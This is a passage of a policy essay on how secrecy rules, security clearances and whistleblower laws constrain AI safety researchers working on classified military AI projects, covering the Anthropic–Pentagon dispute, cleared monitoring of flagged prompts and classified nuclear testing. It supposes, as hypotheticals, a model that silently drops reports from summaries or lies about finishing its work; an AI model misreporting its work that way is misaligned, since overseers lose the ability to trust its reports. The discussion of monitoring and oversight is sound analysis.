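The number of cleared researchers matters too. The Intercept pointed out that the Pentagon has more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian staff. Suppose 100,000 of them each send ten prompts a day and the classifiers flag one prompt in a thousand, producing a thousand alerts a day. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each would get through about a hundred, so OpenAI would need ten cleared people to read them all. With two, most alerts would go unread unless OpenAI made the classifiers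 less sensitive.

### The skill to judge it

Microsoft's "digital escorts" could see the commands they were entering, but many lacked the skill to judge them. According to ProPublica, an engineer in China would describe the job and send the commands, and the escort would paste them into the Pentagon's system. Many escorts were former soldiers with little coding experience, and some earned barely more than the minimum wage. One contractor's team of about 50 handled hundreds of these requests a month, and an escort told ProPublica that the team had to trust the engineers.

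Microsoft replied that escorts had training and that it had other safeguards, including an internal review of requests. Those safeguards may have worked, and ProPublica did not report that any engineer had used the arrangement for sabotage. But the escorts could have caught only the crudest attacks, because the rules required a person with a clearance to do the typing but apparently did not require that person to understand what they typed.

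OpenAI's researchers should do far better, since the company is promising people who work on AI safety for a living. But it may struggle to find enough who are citizens and want the job, and may fill the places with cleared engineers whose main task is to make the product work for the customer. Even a very able engineer in that role might not think to check for missing reports.

Even a good safety researcher may not know the military side. She can see that the model dropped six reports, but may need an intelligence analyst to tell her whether they mattered. The analyst, in turn, may not know that models drop reports. The channel works best if the two can review the same documents together, which the agency would have to arrange.

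A company could test its cleared staff before relying on them by planting known faults in a practice version of the system, including some that no classifier would flag, and counting how many the staff find. No AI company appears to have published results from such a test.

### A way to inform company leaders

Secrecy can also keep the right expert out of a decision that others in the company know about. In October 2016, Reuters reported that Yahoo had secretly built software in 2015 to search all its customers' incoming email for information that US intelligence officials wanted. The government's demand was classified. The chief executive, Marissa Mayer, and the general counsel, Ron Bell, had Yahoo's email engineers write the software without involving the security team.

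The security team found the software within weeks and at first thought hackers had broken in. When the security chief, Alex Stamos, learned that Mayer had approved it, he resigned. He told his staff that a programming flaw could have let hackers read the stored messages. Reuters based this account on former employees. Yahoo called the article misleading and said the scanning it described did not exist on its systems. The New York Times then reported that Yahoo had adapted an existing filter for spam and child abuse images to comply with a secret court order.

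If Reuters was right, the lawyers and engineers who handled the demand lacked the security team's expertise and left a security hole that Stamos's team might have spotted quickly. Nothing in the Reuters report suggests that the government had forbidden Yahoo to consult Stamos. Executives who receive a secret request may tell as few people as possible because that feels safest, and they may leave out the safety chief because he is likely to object.

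An AI company has a similar problem in the other direction when its cleared staff know about a danger and its leaders don't. The company's senior manager will have a clearance, so a cleared researcher can probably raise the danger with them, provided they also have a need to know. But the manager can tell the directors little more than a conclusion. The directors would hear that the company ought to pull its model out of a valuable project, and they would not be allowed to ask why.

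The government could make this easier at the start of a contract. Agencies write guides listing which facts about a project are secret. In these guides, they could specify that neither the existence of a serious safety objection nor the researcher's recommendation to fix, pause or withdraw the model is secret. The board would then at least know how many objections there were and whether anyone had resolved them. This would not suit every project, because even a bare warning could reveal that an operation was under way. A board that cannot hear the reasons might also give too much weight to a nervous researcher or too little to a careful one.

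### How classified safety testing works

Anthropic's testing of Claude for nuclear risks is the best-documented case of safety information passing through a cleared channel. The company wants to know whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon, but it cannot easily find out alone because the knowledge needed to write good questions and grade the answers is secret. So since 2024, specialists from the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, have questioned Claude models in a classified setting and assessed how dangerous the answers are.

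Anthropic learns much less from the tests than the specialists do. In its May 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4, the company said that the agency shares only high-level metrics and guidance, to protect nuclear secrets. Anthropic's cleared staff may hear more, but the company has not said who does or how much they can tell the people who decide on a release. It also said that it runs no nuclear tests of its own and does not publish the agency's results, so readers of the report learn that the tests took place but not how Claude did. The same report gives many of the scores for biological weapons tests.

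The partnership has nevertheless produced something that uncleared people can use. In August 2025 Anthropic described a classifier, developed with the agency, that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones about topics such as power stations or medicine. Because the agency could not share secrets, its experts drew up a list of warning signs that was sensitive but not classified, which Anthropic's ordinary engineers could work with. Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so the two sides tested the classifier on invented ones. It was right about 96 percent of the time in early tests.

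Anthropic then ran the classifier on real traffic. It caught some of the company's own testers, who were trying to get Claude to misbehave and did not know the classifier was on. It also raised false alarms when people asked about Middle East news involving nuclear weapons. Anthropic handled those by reviewing related conversations together.

So a cleared channel can work. The nuclear specialists have the necessary skill, see the model's exact answers, and have found a way to turn secret knowledge into a list that engineers can use. But this case is unusually favorable, because neither Anthropic nor the government wants Claude to teach the public how to build a bomb, and a bad score does the agency no harm. When the military tests a model that it wants to use, a bad score may delay its own project, so its officials have less reason to pass it on.

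The channel also depends on good relations between the company and the government. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the nuclear agency told its teams on March 2, 2026, to pause agency-funded work involving Anthropic's AI and sent the company "stop-work" orders. Days earlier, President Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. It is unclear whether the stop-work orders covered the safety tests. If they did, a dispute over military contracts interrupted tests that protect the public. A judge suspended the president's directive on March 26.

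### Authority to act, and the Anthropic dispute

The one clear remedy OpenAI has named if the government breaks their agreement is to terminate it. That would be a drastic response to one unit's misuse, and the company would lose the contract. A narrower response would be to adjust the classifiers to block a particular kind of request. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over them. But CNBC reported that Altman told employees Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon uses the technology. And under the president's June 2026 memorandum, OpenAI might need prior approval to change its classifiers. The company has not explained how its discretion fits with that rule.

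The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best evidence of what can happen when a company tries to use this kind of authority. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that the company based its proposals on its understanding of how its models behave and fail. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that in surveillance it might collect more about Americans than the user intended. These objections were partly moral, but they were also safety findings from a developer to its customer.

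Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026, and gave him three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If he did not, the Pentagon would either declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government shut a supplier out of defense work, or use emergency powers to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27 the president told every agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation.

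Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, set out the reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations," and objected that the company had asked for an approval role in operational decisions. He later said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic had told the Pentagon it would have to call in real time for an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic could see that as a way to make the ban more flexible, but to a commander it would mean a phone call to San Francisco in the middle of an operation, which the Pentagon understandably would not accept.

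Another item in the memo is more worrying for a safety channel. Michael held it against Anthropic that its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active operations. An executive had apparently asked a contractor about it. Anthropic gave the court press reports saying it had raised concerns with Palantir about the January 3 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding. The California court could not tell from the evidence whether the executive had doubted Claude's ability, the legality of the operation or something else. It found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop anything, and Amodei had told the Pentagon the company had no objection.

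Asking how a model performed, or whether it was fit for a task, is ordinary safety work. If officials treat such questions as disloyal, a sensible company lawyer will advise staff to ask fewer of them. Thirty-eight people who work in AI warned the California court that the government's actions could discourage professional debate. There is no public evidence yet that any company has told its cleared staff to keep quiet.

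### Two courts on the same facts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two places.

The California case concerned a law about the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On August 27, 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that the company had no access to Claude after deployment, that the government had punished it for publicly criticizing the Pentagon, and that it should have had a chance to respond first. She also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on March 4, a day after the formal designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

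Anthropic had argued that a real saboteur would have signed the Pentagon's terms and then secretly tampered with the model, rather than disputing the terms in public. This seems right. But the company also won partly by proving that it could neither see nor stop what the military did with Claude. The judge saw it as less of a threat for that reason, but it also meant that Anthropic could not protect anyone once Claude was in use.

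The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on September 25 under a broader law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function, even with good intentions. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorized and necessary (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

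The majority also responded to Anthropic's point about access. It reasoned that the military will need new versions of Claude, since the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber," and that Anthropic shapes each version through training. On this view, the company's lack of a kill switch matters little, because it can build its preferences into the next model.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as a defense against deceit and subversion, and did not think Congress meant it to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

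The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. The judges disagreed about motive. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

### What the rulings mean for cleared staff

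Anthropic and OpenAI both describe a developer's influence over its model as a safeguard, but the Pentagon treated it as a security risk and the D.C. Circuit let it do so. The majority took "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow," according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in the case. Safety training teaches a model to decline some requests, so on a literal reading nearly every AI developer does what the law describes.

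OpenAI arguably has more influence than Anthropic had, because it can update its classifiers while the military is using the model. The main difference is that the Pentagon agreed to OpenAI's terms. The court stressed that Anthropic had refused a condition the Pentagon considered essential, and OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes." The label is probably not much of a threat to OpenAI as long as relations stay good. But if one of its cleared researchers wanted to block a lawful use she thought was too dangerous, her managers would have to consider what happened to Anthropic, and they might leave the classifier alone.

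The Pentagon's position deserves more sympathy than people who work on AI safety usually give it. Soldiers may die if a tool stops working because somebody at its manufacturer has had second thoughts. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, complains in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses." Elected officials also have a much better claim than a company to decide how the country fights. And the models are hard to predict. At the hearing in May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

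If nobody can fully predict what a model will do, the military also needs the people who understand the model best to alert it when something looks wrong. A company could give up any power to interrupt an operation and still keep the right to watch, warn the commander, and refuse to renew the contract. Anthropic came fairly close to offering this when Amodei repeatedly said he would help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The arrangement would work only if officials promised not to hold a warning against the company that gave it.

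For now the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, and the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it on defense work. Lin's ruling does not change this, because it set aside only the other designation. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

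### Safety teams and auditors under the White House accord

Six companies have promised the White House that they will form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The promise carries out the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.)

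The reported terms do not require the safety teams or the auditors to hold security clearances. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, and could add that requirement. For now, a company could meet the deadline with a safety team and an auditor who look only at its commercial products.

An audit of that kind would still be useful, since the military's models are often closely related to the commercial ones. The auditor could check how the company trains its models and whether it follows up on staff concerns, but would not learn how often a model had failed on a secret network or whether anyone had read the alerts. Readers who saw that OpenAI had passed might well assume that the audit covered its work for the Pentagon.

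The auditors could not get clearances quickly, and their firms would need facility clearances too. At the average wait for contractor employees, someone who applied for a Top Secret clearance on December 31 could expect an answer around the end of August. Large accounting firms already have cleared staff because they audit government departments, but those people may know little about AI.

The accord also leaves out four of the eight companies on the Pentagon's classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Oracle and Reflection. The other four, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, are among the six companies that made the promise. For those four, the January standards could require each safety team to have at least one cleared member and each auditor to list the classified projects it did not examine, by number if the names are secret.

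## Secrecy duties and the power to withdraw a clearance

A safety researcher has to sign Standard Form 312, the government's Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement, before she sees any classified information. Nearly five million cleared people had to sign it in 2013, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues New Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement*. The agreement is between her and the United States, and her employer cannot release her from it.

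### What the form requires

She promises never to reveal classified information to anyone unless she has checked that the government has authorized that person to receive it, or she has written permission to reveal it. The promise covers conversations and unmarked documents as well as papers stamped Secret. If she is unsure whether something is classified, she must ask an authorized official before she repeats it. She will often be unsure about a safety finding, because the officials who decided which facts about the project are secret probably did not consider that a model might leave reports out of its summaries.

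The duty continues after she leaves the project and the company. Only an authorized official can end it, and must do so in writing. She may discuss particular information once the government has declassified it. If she breaks the agreement, she can lose her clearance and her job. The government can also ask a court to block a publication, and she has agreed in advance to hand over any money she earns from an unauthorized disclosure.

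*Standard Form 312* (2013), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, includes a clause that preserves a cleared employee's existing rights to communicate with Congress and to report problems to an inspector general, including "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety." The clause creates no new rights, so its value depends on the whistleblower laws that establish those rights.

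### The duty to report colleagues

Under a directive in force since 2017, cleared staff must report their own foreign travel and close foreign friendships. They must also tell security officials if a cleared colleague refuses to follow security rules, shows unexplained wealth, abuses alcohol or does anything else that raises doubt about whether that person should keep their access. Staff must report any journalist who asks them for classified information, even if they tell the journalist nothing.

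Most of this is sensible. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, drank heavily and drove a Jaguar to work for years before investigators caught him. But the last category is vague. Suppose an engineer says over lunch that the public ought to know how badly the model performs. He has broken no rule, and disagreement with a policy isn't reportable, but a colleague might report him as a precaution. Anyone who wants to find out whether others share a safety concern has to consider that risk.

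### Criminal liability

The Espionage Act of 1917 makes it a crime to willfully give information "relating to the national defense" to someone who has no right to receive it. Each offense carries up to ten years in prison. Congress passed the act long before the present classification system existed, so a prosecutor has to prove that the information relates to national defense, and a classification stamp alone is not enough. This would probably be easy to prove for a flaw in a tool that intelligence analysts use.

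Courts have not accepted a good motive as a defense. Daniel Hale, a former Air Force analyst, gave a reporter documents about drone strikes because he thought the public should know how many bystanders the strikes killed. A judge sentenced him to 45 months in 2021. Reality Winner, who worked for a government contractor, got five years and three months in 2018 for sending a news site one report on Russian attempts to hack US election systems. Neither case involved a fault in a product. Prosecutors might hesitate to charge someone who revealed only that a model drops reports, but a researcher would be unwise to count on that.

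### Publishing after leaving

In prepublication review, the government inspects what a person with access to secrets wants to publish before it appears. Standard Form 312 does not require this review, but people who get access to compartmented information also sign Form 4414, which does. They must submit anything that touches on that information, even a novel, and the agency is supposed to answer within 30 working days, or about six weeks. That may be too long for someone who wants to warn the public before a model's release.

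The Pentagon's rules for contractors also bar a company from releasing information about a classified contract, even unclassified information, without the review that the contract specifies. So even if a researcher has signed only the standard form, her employer may be unable to let her publish while she works there.

The leading case on people who leave is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA analyst, published a book in 1977 about the agency's work in South Vietnam. He had promised in 1968 to submit such writing for review but did not submit the book. For the purposes of the case, the government did not claim that the book contained classified information. The Court still held that he had breached a duty of trust and that all his profits belonged to the government. He had received about $60,000 in advances by the time the government sued.

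According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Snepp v. United States*, the case established that agreements of this kind do not violate employees' free speech rights. Three justices dissented, objecting that the Court had imposed a drastic remedy, without full argument, to enforce advance control over criticism of the government. The majority's rule still stands. In 2016, Matthew Bissonnette, a former Navy SEAL who wrote about the raid that killed Osama bin Laden without submitting his manuscript for review, agreed to pay the government more than $6.6 million.

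A researcher who leaves an AI company faces different risks depending on which secrecy agreement she signed. If she had compartmented access and writes a paid book about that work without review, she could lose everything she earns from it, even if every fact in the book is harmless. A free blog post has no profits for the government to take, but a court could order her to submit future writing for review. If she signed only Standard Form 312, she can publish without asking as long as she reveals nothing classified, but she bears the risk of misjudging what is classified. She could safely write something as general as Jan Leike's complaint that safety had taken second place to products, but describing the specific fault that made her resign would be much riskier.

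### How a company's agreement differs

AI companies also make their staff sign confidentiality agreements, but they enforce these themselves, by dismissing employees or suing them for damages, a court order or the return of money. A company cannot send anyone to prison, although a prosecutor can bring charges for theft of trade secrets. It also has to consider how suing a safety researcher would look to customers and potential recruits.

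The company can waive its agreement at any time. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to promise never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. After Vox reported this in May 2024, OpenAI dropped the practice and released most former employees from the promise within about a week. OpenAI could not have released anyone from Standard Form 312, however bad the publicity, because only the government can do that.

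A cleared researcher owes secrecy to both her company and the government. Her company's permission doesn't free her to reveal a government secret, and the company can still object to the release of her finding after an official declassifies it. Judges generally will not let a private employer use confidentiality to stop someone from reporting a crime to the authorities, but if the details are classified, the officials who receive the report must have the right clearance.

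### What officials may not classify

Section 1.7 of Executive Order 13526 bars officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or error, prevent embarrassment, restrain competition, or delay the release of something that needs no protection. It also bars them from classifying basic scientific research unless it is clearly related to national security.

An official may still keep an embarrassing fact secret if its release would also damage national security. It can take decades to find out whether embarrassment or security was the main reason. A case about evidence in court, rather than the rules on classification, shows the same problem. In 1948 a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment, and nine people died, including civilian engineers. Three widows sued and asked for the accident report. The Air Force refused, saying the report would reveal military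 secrets, and in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court ruled for the Air Force without reading the report. When the report finally became public, it described poor maintenance and contained little about the secret equipment.

The families tried to reopen the case, but a federal appeals court refused in 2005. It did not think the Air Force had committed fraud, because even ordinary details about a B-29 might have helped an enemy in the 1950s. The court may have been right, but by the same reasoning, an official who wanted to hide a faulty AI model could nearly always find a respectable reason to do so.

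A cleared person who challenges a classification must do so in writing, but can simply ask why the information is secret. The agency should reply within 60 days. After 120 days without an answer, the challenger can go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, a group of senior officials from several agencies. A contractor's employee would normally raise the question through her company first. Challengers must keep the information secret in the meantime, so the process is of little use for a fault that could soon hurt someone.

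There appears to be no current government-wide figure for how often challenges succeed. In the mid-2010s, the office that supervises classification counted several hundred formal challenges in some years, compared with tens of millions of decisions to classify. Agencies changed the classification in some of those cases. The small number of challenges seems more important than the success rate. Perhaps people settle most disputes informally, or think a formal challenge will hurt their careers.

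### Three findings about a model

What a researcher may say depends more on where a finding came from than on how alarming it is.

Suppose a company's own tests, on invented office tasks, show that a model often lies about whether it has finished its work. Officials cannot classify that result unless the company ran the tests for them. A confidentiality agreement may still bind the company's researchers, but the company itself could publish the result, as AI developers often do with such findings.

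Now suppose the same model tells the same lie to analysts on a classified network. She can still talk about the company's tests, but she probably has to keep secret where the lie occurred, how often and during what task. Telling uncleared colleagues what to look for is awkward, because a sudden request to check whether the model lies about long intelligence summaries may give away what she saw. She should ask an official to approve a neutral sentence that she can pass on, much as government nuclear specialists gave Anthropic's engineers a list of warning signs that contained no secrets.

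She can say least about a score from a classified evaluation. If the government marks the score Secret, she cannot reveal it, even though her company trained the model and sells it to the public. She also can't hint that the new model did worse than the last one, or confirm a leaked figure, because a leak does not declassify anything. If the score would reveal information about nuclear weapons design, section 1.7 may not help her. The Atomic Energy Act makes such information secret from the moment anyone produces it, and the executive order does not override that law.

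### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private, while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government. They did not name the affected algorithms in the statement, and they wrote that they were "not publishing our methods or exact discovery timelines."

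On the public evidence, the companies are withholding the research voluntarily. In their statement, they present this as their own choice. They had consulted officials closely about what to disclose and when, but they mentioned no order, classification or contract that required silence. The rules on classification would not obviously cover a discovery that a company made with its own model and money. No law makes cryptographic research secret from the moment it is created, as the Atomic Energy Act does for information about nuclear weapons. The government can impose secrecy on a patent application, and export law may limit what staff tell foreign colleagues, but neither generally prevents a company from publishing its research.

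Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have paused AI-powered cryptography research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's main code-breaking agency, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story of December 7. A day earlier, VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, had reported the request but found it unclear whether every company had complied. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, quoted Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as saying that companies must act responsibly "as they committed in the historic White House Accord." The accord is not legally binding and the pause is voluntary, but refusing might harm a company, and all three have seen what the Pentagon did to Anthropic after it refused a request.

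There is good reason to withhold the methods, because criminals could use them before banks and websites had switched to other algorithms. Anthropic does publish its cryptographic results when that danger is absent. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes two attacks in detail and notes that neither affected any system in production. Anthropic also released a paper on theoretical weaknesses in two newer algorithms days before the joint statement.

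Secrecy also did harm. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes an "information vacuum" that people online filled with claims that widely used encryption was badly compromised or completely broken. Bitcoin's price fell sharply. The government had already said that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), but outsiders could not check this.

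Suppose an employee of one of the companies thinks the danger is worse than the statement suggests. She is already bound by her company's confidentiality agreement, so she could lose her job and be sued if she leaked the method. It is unclear whether the leak would also be a crime, because the Espionage Act isn't limited to classified information, but courts have generally looked for information that the government itself kept secret. If the NSA had shown her its own classified analysis of the weakness, she would clearly have a duty to the government to keep that analysis secret.

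Her position could soon get worse. The Jerusalem Post reports that the NSA is considering requiring people in the AI industry to hold clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and that it wants to see any significant findings first. Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. Sam Altman has said the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in this field.

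A clearance would not by itself make her findings secret, because Standard Form 312 covers only classified information. But the government could remove her from the work by withdrawing the clearance, and requiring one would exclude most foreign cryptographers. The NSA has relied on weaker controls before. In 1981, after disputes over academic research on codes, a panel recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the agency before publication, and researchers remained free to ignore its objections.

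The NSA also has a motive to keep a weakness secret, because it breaks codes. But on December 2 it publicly urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to newer encryption, which suggests that it did not mainly want to exploit the flaw.

### What a person loses with a clearance

An AI researcher who loses her clearance has to leave the classified project, but her company can usually give her commercial work. Someone at a contractor that does only classified work may lose their job. AI researchers are therefore better placed to object than most cleared workers, at least while the rest of the industry wants to hire them. A security officer or a sales engineer for government customers risks much more by objecting.

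Contractor employees have some protection. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled for an aeronautical engineer who had lost his clearance and his job over accusations from people he never got to question. The following year, President Eisenhower ordered that contractor employees normally get written reasons and a hearing. The government can still suspend a person's access while it investigates. An employer can also take the researcher off the classified contract, which ends her need for access without a hearing or any finding that she did something wrong.

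### What courts will review

*Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) is the main case on whether anyone outside the executive branch can review a clearance decision. Thomas Egan worked as a laborer at a submarine facility in Washington State. The Navy denied him a clearance, citing past convictions and a drinking problem, then dismissed him because his job required a clearance. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' complaints.

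The Supreme Court ruled against Egan by five votes to three. It held that the board could check whether his job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed its procedures, but not whether he deserved a clearance. The majority reasoned that nobody has a right to a clearance and that the decision is a prediction about future behavior that outsiders are poorly equipped to make. The Court left Congress free to provide for more review.

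Egan did not claim that the Navy had punished him for his opinions. A few months later, in *Webster v. Doe*, the Court let a dismissed CIA employee pursue constitutional claims against the agency. Lawyers still disagree about whether a person who loses a clearance for criticizing the government can bring such claims.

### Clearances as punishment

Mark Zaid, a lawyer who has represented whistleblowers, is litigating that question. In March 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to revoke the clearances of Zaid and others, including Hillary Clinton and Kamala Harris, according to ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). Zaid sued, and on December 23, 2025, Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia granted a preliminary injunction, writing in *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025) that officials may not use their power to retaliate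 against people for their speech. The government restored Zaid's clearance, Law & Crime reports. Ali left agencies free to revoke it for another reason through their usual procedures.

The government appealed. At the hearing on May 14, 2026, its lawyer argued that courts cannot review a president's decision to revoke a clearance, whatever the reason, including race, religion or refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, according to Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al*. In a brief supporting Zaid, the ACLU of D.C. (2026) argued that *Egan* does not prevent constitutional review, and that the president's power over clearances is not absolute because Congress has passed laws on them. The ACLU's reading of *Egan* seems better, since that case was about what an employment board could review. The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

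If the government wins, a court might be unable to help a researcher who lost her clearance for criticizing a model, even if an official had written down that reason. She might also struggle to find a lawyer, because a lawyer without a clearance can't hear the classified parts of her case. The Knight Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, warned the court that retaliatory revocations would make it harder for clients to find lawyers in national security matters.

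In spring 2025 the president also issued orders against several large law firms whose clients or lawyers he disliked. Among other penalties, he had agencies suspend the security clearances of the firms' staff. Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued, and four judges ruled largely or wholly in their favor by the end of June. The Justice Department (2026) has appealed all four rulings. Nine other firms made deals with the president, promising a total of nearly $1 billion of free legal work.

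The closest example to an AI company is SentinelOne, which sells cybersecurity software. One of its executives, Chris Krebs, had run the government's cybersecurity agency during the 2020 election and had publicly rejected Trump's claims of fraud. In a memorandum of April 9, 2025, Trump revoked Krebs's clearance. He also suspended, pending a review, the clearances of Krebs's colleagues at SentinelOne, who had nothing to do with what Krebs said about the election.

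SentinelOne said fewer than ten of its employees had clearances and that it expected no material effect on its business. Krebs resigned a week later to fight the order and said the decision was his alone. A company with hundreds of cleared staff and large military contracts would have had a stronger reason to want him to leave. Its employees might also have wanted him to leave, because his opinions would have put their jobs at risk.

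### Oppenheimer's advice on the hydrogen bomb

Unlike these people, J. Robert Oppenheimer lost his clearance at least partly over a technical judgment. In 1949 he chaired a committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, on moral and technical grounds, against rushing to build the hydrogen bomb. The commission suspended his clearance in December 1953. The charges covered his past ties to communists and his opposition to the bomb.

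A three-member board heard Oppenheimer's case in the spring of 1954. The majority found him loyal and discreet with secrets, but recommended against restoring his clearance, partly because his attitude to the hydrogen bomb program disturbed them. The Atomic Energy Commission agreed by four votes to one in June, a day before his consulting contract would have expired. Its majority based the decision on his associations and character, not on the hydrogen bomb. The case against him had some basis, because he had admitted lying to security officers about an approach on behalf of the Soviets.

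In 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision to revoke his clearance because the commission had used a flawed process. Officials had been able to stop hearing his advice without proving it wrong. Once they had opened his file, they could find other reasons, as they could for most people who have led eventful lives.

### Anthropic's clearances

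Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon is evidence to the contrary, because the company's staff still had their clearances when it sued in March. Officials used contracts and the supply-chain label against the company but, as far as has been reported, took no action against individual employees.

This is evidence against the idea that officials automatically withdraw clearances in a dispute over safety. It would be stronger if the Pentagon had had no use for the staff, but the president had given it six months to phase out Claude, and it may have needed cleared people at Anthropic who understood the system during that time. Anthropic also made its statement early in the dispute, and it has not said publicly whether all of those employees still have their clearances.

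## Where a cleared employee or reserve officer can report a safety concern

A cleared researcher who finds a dangerous fault in a model can report it to certain officials without breaking her secrecy agreement, and several laws forbid her employer from punishing her for it. These laws differ considerably, and which one applies depends mostly on which part of the government her project serves.

The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2019) defines whistleblowing as a lawful disclosure, to an "authorized recipient," of information that the person reasonably believes is evidence of wrongdoing. In practice, a disclosure has to meet four conditions before the law protects it:

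- The speaker belongs to a group that the law covers, such as contractors' employees or members of the armed forces.
- The subject is one that the law lists, such as a crime or a danger to the public.
- The recipient is on the law's list too.
- The route is lawful, which for secrets means a secure room or network and a recipient who may receive them.

She can lose the protection if she gets any of these wrong. An engineer who accurately reports a deadly fault to an inspector general still breaks the rules if the report is classified and he sends it by ordinary email. Even when a disclosure follows every rule, these laws protect only the person who makes it and do not require anyone to fix the model.

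### Employees of Pentagon contractors

The main law for employees of Pentagon contractors is 10 U.S.C. 4701. They may report gross mismanagement of a Pentagon contract, gross waste, abuse of authority, a violation of law related to a contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They may report to members of Congress, representatives of congressional committees, inspectors general, the GAO, law enforcement, courts, the Pentagon officials who manage the contract, and company staff whose job includes handling misconduct.

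A danger counts under this law even if nobody has broken a rule. This matters for AI because probably no law forbids a company from supplying a model that omits reports from its summaries. But the danger has to be to the public, and it is less clear whether a fault that mainly threatens soldiers or people abroad would qualify. If officials knew about the fault and kept relying on the model, the researcher would do well to report gross mismanagement too.

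An employee whose company retaliates against her usually has three years to complain to the Pentagon's inspector general. If the Pentagon denies her a remedy, or issues no order within 210 days, she can sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury. This is the strongest remedy available to cleared staff at an AI company, and the law also gives it to a contractor's uncleared employees.

The law may not cover every AI deal. It refers to contracts and grants, but the Pentagon's 2025 award to OpenAI was an "other transaction," a flexible type of agreement exempt from most procurement law. It is unclear whether a court would treat people working under such an agreement as a contractor's employees.

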